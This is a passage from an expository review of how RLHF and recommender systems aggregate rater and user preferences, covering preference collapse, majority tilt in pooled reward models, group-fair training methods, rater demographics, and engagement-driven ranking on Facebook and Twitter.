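Winning the pooled vote by a little can still mean winning almost every time in the finished chatbot if τ, the strength of the KL penalty, is small. If the starting model produces A with probability q and B otherwise, and a share p of raters prefer A, the fitted gap in scores is ln[p/(1 − p)], and the odds of A after ideal optimization are

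q/(1 − q) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/τ)

The exponent 1/τ enlarges the lead. With τ = 0.1, training raises the vote's odds to the tenth power. The table shows how often the chatbot produces A after training if it starts with A and B equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | Gap in scores | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

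Without any penalty, even a 51% majority would get its preferred answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. This collapse can happen even if the reward model predicts the vote perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not prevent it.

A chatbot that matches the vote can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, a chatbot that gives out A and B at random in those proportions satisfies members of the larger group 70% of the time and members of the smaller group 30% of the time, or 58% of users overall. Giving everyone A satisfies 70%. Amplification therefore serves a developer who wants to maximize total approval, but the smaller group never gets the answer it prefers.

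Optimization amplifies the lead of the highest-scoring answer, which may not be the majority's favourite. In the high-street example, Bradley-Terry training gives the compromise C a score only 0.23 higher than A and B. With τ = 0.1 and all four answers equally likely at the start, the chatbot would produce C about 84% of the time and A only 8%.

The starting model can delay or reverse these effects. If it produces A only 1% of the time, a 70% vote for A raises that to 2.3% when τ is 1 and to 98% when τ is 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore leave the majority with an answer it dislikes, and a weak one lets the majority's preference override almost any starting point.

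Xiao and colleagues tested this part of the theory by training two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on a public dataset of human comparisons. When the starting models generated two answers to the same prompt, they often assigned one a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Differences in length may explain this, because an answer's probability is the product of its word probabilities, so longer answers are usually less likely.

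With τ = 1, the chatbots' preferences were far from matching the reward model's after standard RLHF. When Xiao and colleagues replaced most of the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, their measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues for the claim that preference collapse affects under-represented groups most. But they measured the distance between a chatbot and a reward model, and did not identify any groups of raters. Their experiments support the claim that standard RLHF distorts the pooled vote, but don't show which groups lose as a result.

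### Experiments with built-in disagreement

To find out which groups a pooled reward model serves poorly, researchers have constructed groups of raters, choosing what each group prefers and how many comparisons it supplies. They then check how well the model reflects each group's preferences. If they change only the mix of raters, they can attribute a group's poorer results to its share of the data. But this design assumes that raters belong to stable groups with different preferences, which is uncertain for real raters. Researchers can use it to study how pooling affects such groups, but not to learn how common they are or how strongly they disagree in practice.

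Siththaranjan and colleagues created a disagreement by combining data collected under two different instructions. In some comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. The researchers fitted reward models to each kind of comparison and to a pooled mixture of both, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the pooled model on 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model (68.2% against 72.6%).

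The researchers had to alter the dataset to test this properly. Most of the harmlessness comparisons used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a pooled model could infer from the prompt which instruction applied and follow it. To remove this clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction.

The same thing could happen with groups of people. If drivers and bus passengers ask different kinds of questions, a pooled reward model can learn to suit each group on the questions that group asks, even without data on who the raters are. This would produce targeting, and the groups would compete only over prompts that both send.

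Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect disagreement without labels for the two instructions. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the mixture. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters are applying different standards, though it would not identify those raters.

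### What happens as one group grows

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of group size by varying the proportions of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to play the raters. They fitted one reward model to everyone's comparisons and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table averages their two accuracy figures, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

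| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in the model's accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the other group is twice as large. At 10 to 1, the model is wrong about the minority more often than a coin flip would be. But a developer who tested it on the same mix of raters would see almost the same accuracy as in the balanced case, because the minority makes up so little of the test.

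The groups agreed on some choices. If they had always made opposite choices, a single model could not have averaged more than 50% across the two, but it averaged 68.6% in the balanced case. Even with this partial agreement, the larger group's preferences displaced the smaller group's.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the pooled reward models to train a chatbot based on Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the trained chatbot won 54% to 56% of comparisons when judged by the majority's preferences, but only 45% to 46% when judged by the minority's. Training had apparently made it slightly worse for the minority.

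These results fit a majority tilt, but each test used only 50 prompts, too few to be confident about a five-point difference from 50%. The majority's win rates were about the same when the groups were equal, so it gained nothing clear from its larger share of the data. The imbalance mainly made the chatbot worse for the minority. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment tests how pooling works on consistent artificial raters and provides no evidence about people.

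A pooled reward model can also serve groups poorly when they are equal in size. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. One group of 20 wanted short answers, another 20 wanted detailed ones, and the other 20 wanted technical, formal ones. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted 46.9% of choices correctly overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst.

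Sorting the comparisons into three clusters and fitting a separate model to each raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the original gap as a majority dominating two minorities, but their design gave all three groups the same number of raters. The experiment can therefore show how much accuracy is lost by fitting one model to conflicting tastes, but not an effect of group size.

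Even that conclusion is shaky, because the pooled model did worse than a coin flip. It had 768 input features and only about 730 training comparisons, so it may have fitted chance patterns in the data. The researchers call the setting noise-free, but the simulated raters followed their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time, which limits how accurate any model could be. They used the reward models only to score existing answers, not to train a chatbot, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is untested.

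### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper of the same name, is designed to stop a large group of raters from dominating. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the paper's experiments with GPT-4 as the raters, every rater was in the correct group after four rounds.

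At each step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm then calculates the average reward that the chatbot's current answers would earn from each group, and adjusts the chatbot to raise the lowest average. A group's size no longer affects its weight. In the Tulu2 experiments, the chatbot won 56% to 60% of comparisons when judged by the preferences of the groups that had been minorities under pooling, and 55% to 58% when judged by those of the other groups.

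The method worked especially well when the groups' preferences were compatible. In a smaller test, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with 80% of the comparisons favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short, which suited both groups.

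To find the worst-off group, the developer has to compare scores from different reward models, but only the differences between scores within each model are meaningful. Adding the same amount to all of one group's scores could make that group look the best off without changing which responses it prefers. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale before training starts, and that choice can determine which group the chatbot learns to please.

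*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes a further problem for small groups. MaxMin-RLHF gives a small group full weight, but estimates what the group wants only from that group's own comparisons. If there are few comparisons, the estimate is poor, and the chatbot may be trained to satisfy a preference that nobody has. In a repeat of the film-review experiment, the minority needed to be about 20% of the raters before MaxMin-RLHF served it roughly as well as the majority.

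The proposed alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups share some tastes. It trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons to pick up qualities that matter to raters in general, then learns how much weight each group puts on those qualities. Even a small group can then benefit from the other groups' comparisons.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority wanted text that was mainly positive but also short. For school maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

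| Minority's share of raters | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for every minority share tested on reviews, and for minorities of up to 10% on maths. MaxMin-RLHF did better for maths minorities of 15% and 20%. A likely reason is that the shared layer pulls the estimate of the minority's tastes toward everyone else's, which helps when the minority has supplied few comparisons and hurts when it has supplied enough for its tastes to be estimated from them alone. The exact minority share at which MaxMin-RLHF overtakes SharedRep-RLHF is uncertain because the maths results are erratic.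 MaxMin-RLHF served a 1% minority better than a 5% one, although more data should have helped.

A group's size therefore affects both its weight in the objective and the amount of evidence about its preferences. MaxMin-RLHF removes only the difference in weight. SharedRep-RLHF partly makes up for the lack of evidence, but the experiments used groups designed to share a preference that the method could learn. The experiments also treated each rater's group as known. With real data, a developer would first have to discover that a group making up 1% of raters existed.

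## Experiments that change who does the rating

Experiments with simulated raters don't show how much the choice of raters matters when the raters are people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) by training copies of the same language model on ratings from different groups of people and comparing the results.

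### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a paid research website. Each person read five prompts with one answer to each, and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and about three people rated each answer. All the prompts involved gender, and some came from datasets meant to provoke bad behaviour. The answers came from a small chatbot without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants probably saw more offensive answers than users of a commercial chatbot would.

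Raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time. But when the researchers compared 14 demographic groups with a reference group on each of the five scales, only 7 of the 70 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any scale.

Some of the seven differences are too strong to be due to chance. Men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic or biased. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call an answer sensitive or emotionally aware, as were Black participants than White participants. The 18% in the paper's description of men as rating answers "18% less toxic" is a change in odds. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man has a chance of about 45%. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance for a White participant corresponds to 59% for a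 Black participant, and a 50% chance for a liberal corresponds to 56% for a conservative.

People in the same group also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For toxicity it was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A rater's gender or politics is therefore a poor guide to how that person will rate a particular answer, much as Raj found for how people use a rating scale. If raters form blocs that cut across these categories, comparing men with women would miss them.

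### How the trained models differed

The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot to favour the higher-rated answer in each pair. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked each one as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

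Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Both versions of each model started from the same point, so their pretraining text cannot explain these differences.

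Conservatives and Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. A likely explanation is that lenient raters approve of answers that stricter raters would reject, so the model learns a lower standard. This fits all three comparisons, because the group that judged the original answers more harshly always produced the model with the better score.

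But the scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 85% of them, but that standard could still reflect how White liberals see emotional awareness and leave out what other people value. Ali and colleagues' experiment shows that different raters produce different models. But the groups did not rate the finished models, so it does not show that each group's model pleases that group more, which courting requires.

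The researchers also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. The table compares the effects of these choices with those of changing the raters. GRPO, in the last row, is a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| What changed | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
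| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority verdict | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

Only the toxicity rows can be compared directly, and among those, changing the raters had the smallest effect. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

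Replacing one group entirely with another is also a bigger change than a developer would normally make. In this study, 748 participants were White and 138 were Black. Raising the Black share of those two groups from 16% to 50% would change emotional awareness by about 0.016 if the effect were proportional, though the experiments with simulated groups suggest it may not be. The compared groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, so the study does not test whether a larger group dominates a smaller one.

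Ali and colleagues argue that majority voting did worse than keeping every rating because it suppresses minority views, but their other results suggest it may have done worse mainly because it added noise. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting lowered toxicity by 0.158, little better than picking one rater at random, at 0.146. Averaging the ratings of each answer lowered it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though averaging also hides who disagreed. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but it also discarded most of the data.

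### Whose opinions the models match

Researchers can also start with a finished model and ask whose opinions it expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some of the models were trained only on internet text, and others were also trained on human feedback.

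The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each choice with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N choices in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the match is

1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves. Suppose half of a group chooses the first of four options and half the second, while the model always chooses the first. Half of the model's probability has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the match is 0.83. The table gives averages over all the questions for one model from each company before feedback training and one after it.

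| Group | OpenAI, before | OpenAI, after | AI21, before | AI21, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's earlier model matched conservatives and liberals equally well, and it matched low earners better than high earners. The later model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals and high earners best. AI21's model also moved slightly toward liberals but still matched low earners better.

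The model text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table worse than its predecessor did, so the apparent majority tilt means only that the match worsened less for liberals and high earners. For most questions it gave one choice a probability above 99%, and few groups are that united. On contentious topics it tended to give the most common answer among liberals and moderates, such as approving of Joe Biden, as if everyone in those groups gave it. Strong optimization can cause this kind of collapse when it enlarges one answer's small lead.

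OpenAI's models best matched the opinions of people like the contractors who rated InstructGPT, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues caution that this does not establish a link, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Another reason for caution is that the models matched people over 65 poorly both with and without feedback training, so the near absence of that age group among the InstructGPT contractors may not explain the poor match.

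### What reward models inherit

If raters' opinions cause such a lean, it should appear in reward models, which learn directly from raters' choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions from the same collection. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of demographic groups.

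How well a reward model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. On questions drawn from PRISM, the models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings (1 would mean identical order). The correlation reached 0.91 for income groups but was only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South who had less formal education. This is closer to the pattern for models without feedback training than to the pattern for text-davinci-003.

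The ranking could be consistent even if the reward models don't share a political leaning. A model that scores all the answers to a question almost equally gives them nearly even probabilities, so it will match any group whose members are evenly divided. Groups whose members disagree more could then rank highly on every such model, whatever their views.

Reward models also start out as language models, so some of their values may predate any rating. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and to 53 variations on that question. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same human preferences.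 The Llama-based model scored versions of "freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model favored versions of "love".

The other models showed the same pattern. The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships and none about individual freedom or achievement. The averages for Llama-based models were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about freedom or achievement. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Gemma before any preference training. They also trained reward models on different sources and amounts of preference data, and the difference persisted.

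The test was narrow because it used only one-word answers, but the result shows that two reward models can end up with different values after training on the same raters' judgments. A finished model's bias toward certain values is therefore weak evidence about who rated it. Ali and colleagues' comparisons are more informative because they changed the raters and kept the starting model the same.

### When ratings misstate preferences

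Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable raters' preferences are by looking for cases where someone had rated the same thing twice, or two things with the same meaning. One PRISM participant scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, a person rated the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 out of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30.

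The researchers classified 44 repeated ratings from PRISM and concluded that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected one that the rater had made up on the spot. They had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the result does not mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. Carelessness does not seem to be the whole explanation, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content.

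If inconsistency were purely random, the measured differences between men and women or liberals and conservatives would be smaller than the true ones. But inconsistent raters also tend to judge prompts less harshly, so a developer who screens raters for consistency will tend to end up with a harsher group, even if the demographic mix stays the same. We don't yet know whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

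Asking raters to pick a winner can also exaggerate how much they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge separately whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. Three people judged each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so choosing one winner would discard another answer that most raters accepted.

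Chua and colleagues attribute this to Malaysia's different cultural and historical perspectives. For instance, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible dates for the country's independence, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963. But raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved answers, close to the observed 79%. The study is therefore better evidence that people often accept several answers than that their choices reflect distinct cultural views. When people accept several answers, a model that always gives the majority's favourite disadvantages the minority less than a count of first choices suggests.

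### What raters are for

Whether a majority's influence is a fault depends on why the developer asked people for ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences as researchers. They preferred contractors who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. On this account, it is reasonable to remove raters who disagree with the designers, and a mismatch with American public opinion is not in itself a fault.

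When a developer uses ratings as evidence and the question has a correct answer, there is a good argument for following the majority. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters, it is right 92% of the time. The argument fails if the raters share a misconception. It also fails if only a few of them can recognize a harm, in which case the developer needs a diverse pool more than a proportional one. If the developer instead wants to know what a community finds offensive, the answer is the split itself, and recording only the majority view from a 70–30 split would misrepresent the community.

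Raters with authority decide on behalf of the public, like members of a small legislature. Majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements, and people have more reason to accept it if they lose on some issues and win on others. But on Coyne's account, raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, so contractors chosen because they agree with the developer do not qualify.

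| Role of the raters | Who should rate | When a majority's influence is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | The majority departs from what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | The majority shares a mistake or overrules those who know better |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The score hides how many people disagree |
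| Authority | A random or representative sample | The sample is skewed, or the same people lose every time |

Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for different qualities, because one role for raters rarely suits them all. Designers could decide on a chatbot's tone themselves, consult knowledgeable raters about medicine doses, and let a representative group decide how it handles political controversies. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of who should decide.

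Ali and colleagues judge training methods by how much they lower the toxicity scores GPT-4o-mini assigns, as if toxicity had a correct measure, but they also call for including more groups of raters. In their results, models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. That is a reason to give those ratings less weight if raters are there to supply evidence and GPT-4o-mini's scores are accurate, but not if raters are there to represent the public.

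## Recommenders and feeds trained on clicks and ratings

A recommender, which suggests films, songs or posts, learns from whoever uses it, whereas chatbot developers choose many of the people who rate their models. The recommender's heaviest users supply the most data. A recommender also shows different things to different users, so it can suit one group without giving everyone else the same suggestions.

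### How common tastes shape the predictions

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings of other users. In a simple version, the system assigns one number to each user and one to each film, and multiplies the two to predict a rating. It chooses the numbers that minimize the average squared error. In this invented example, six people give +1 to films they like and −1 to films they dislike. The last row and the last column show the numbers that fit best.

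| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | User's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Film's number | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |

The model predicts every rating from users 1 to 4 correctly. Users 5 and 6 share the others' opinion of films A and D but not of B and C, so the model does best by giving them a zero. It then predicts that they will rate every film zero, which is no help in choosing one. The average squared error is 0.33. If the films' numbers matched the tastes of users 5 and 6 instead, the error would be 0.67.

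The error is averaged over ratings, so a person who has rated 200 films counts ten times as much as one who has rated 20. If each rating from users 5 and 6 counted three times, the model would learn those two users' tastes and predict zero for everyone else. The same would happen if they gave +2 and −2 where the others gave +1 and −1, because the errors are squared. A group's influence therefore grows with its size, its activity and the strength of its ratings, much as a group of voters gains influence from size, turnout and responsiveness.

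With two numbers for each user and each film, the model could fit all six people perfectly. Real systems use many more than two, but they also have to cover many more tastes, and learning a rare taste reduces the average error only slightly.

*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that users may get poor recommendations either because their tastes are unusual or because they have supplied too little data. Its remedy, cost-sensitive learning, gives more weight in training to users who get poor recommendations, which made quality more even across users. In the six-person example, though, extra weight would only change which group gets poor recommendations, because the model is too small to fit both.

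### Which groups get better recommendations

The largest group does not always get the best recommendations. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared recommendation accuracy by age and gender in two datasets and found differences that only sometimes favored the larger group.

In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) studied children's recommendations using film ratings from MovieLens, listening histories from Last.fm and book ratings from Book-Crossing. The main age group was 18 to 49 for films and books and 17 to 29 for music. The table gives scores for one widely used algorithm, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when items the user actually chose appear near the top of a list of 50 recommendations.

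| Data | Children's share of users | Children | Main age group | Older adults | Children, after training on children's data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.7% | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.302 | 0.197 |
| Music | 18% | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Books | 3.8% | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.034 |

The main age group got the best film recommendations, but children got the best music recommendations, even though they were a minority. This is probably because the songs children played were about 23% more popular on average than the main group's, and recommenders tend to suggest popular items. For books, the difference between children and the main group could be due to chance. By another measure, children got the worst book recommendations, because the recommended genres matched children's reading less closely than other people's.

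A smaller group can get worse recommendations than a larger one and still benefit from sharing a model with it. When Ungruh and colleagues removed everyone else's data, children's film and book recommendations became much less accurate. Only 218 children were left in the film data, too few to learn much from. The adults' ratings apparently contained a lot of information useful for predicting what children would like. Small groups also gained from shared data in the experiments with simulated raters.

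Even groups of equal size can get unequal results. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, took 3,000 users from each of three datasets and divided them into thirds by how much they liked popular items. On MovieLens, which uses a five-point scale, one algorithm's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.75 points for the least mainstream third and 0.70 for the most mainstream. The least mainstream third also had the largest errors on Last.fm and on MyAnimeList, an anime site. But on Last.fm the middle third had the smallest average error, at 34, compared with 42 for the least mainstream third and 41 for the most mainstream.

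All three groups had 1,000 members, so group size cannot explain the difference. It more likely arises because obscure films have fewer ratings and their fans differ from each other as well as from everyone else.

Kowald also compared the popularity of the films recommended to each user with that of the films the user had already chosen. For the least mainstream third of users, the recommended films were 57% more popular than the chosen ones, compared with 22% for the most mainstream third. The system therefore pulled people with unusual tastes further toward what other people watch. This is a form of majority tilt, although it works through shared predictions rather than a single list shown to everyone.

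### Personalization as an alternative to pooling

One way to reduce the tilt is to pool less. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several models together and combined them differently for each user. They found that recommendations for people with unusual tastes need more rounds of training to reach their best, so training that stops when the average user is well served stops too early for these people. To compensate, their method adjusts how much each user's errors count during training.

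Tailoring a recommender to each group can help one group and hurt another. Schedl and Bauer (2019), in *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, tailored a Last.fm recommender to different age groups and found that results improved for everyone up to 18 and worsened for adults. Ungruh and colleagues trained personalized algorithms on children's data alone and found no such gain for children. Whether tailoring helps a group probably depends on how much data the group has and how much its tastes overlap with other people's.

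Personalization can remove a tilt toward majority tastes because a fan of obscure documentaries and a fan of action films no longer have to share one ranking. But it also lets the system target each group with whatever keeps that group clicking. This matters little for films but more for political news. In controlled experiments reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), combining personalization with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarized and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme content.

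Even when feeds are personalized, a publisher usually writes one post for everyone. The ranking algorithm determines who sees it, but the publisher controls the content and can change it in response to clicks and ratings.

### How Facebook's ranking changed what parties posted

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. To measure the change's success, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

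On Facebook, before any multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with 10 likes and 10 significant comments earned 310. The points did not depend on whether the commenters approved of the post, so a publisher could gain by provoking opponents into commenting. This differs from an election, where provoking opponents into voting hurts a candidate.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to make bad content.

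Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team attributed this to the new algorithm. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Polish parties described the result as a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

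In these cases people did the learning. Party staff could see which posts spread and write more like them, while the points system determined whose reactions mattered most. One long comment counted as much as 30 likes, so parties had reason to court people who argue online, whatever their share of the electorate. This resembles Myerson's result that the vote-counting rule affects which voters a candidate courts.

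The evidence comes mostly from what parties told Facebook, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate. Parties also have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period measured began in autumn 2017, before the algorithm change, and followed clashes over Catalan independence. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Not every divisive publisher gained traffic, either; the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

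Facebook's data scientists nevertheless concluded that heavy weighting of reshares had amplified angry voices. Many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse, although tests showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. In spring 2020, for political and health posts, Facebook reduced the weight of predicted reshares and comments further down the sharing chain. Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other topics if it would reduce engagement.

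### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

A feed that maximizes engagement may not serve even the people whose clicks train it if they engage with posts they dislike. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed by asking the user questions about all the tweets in random order.

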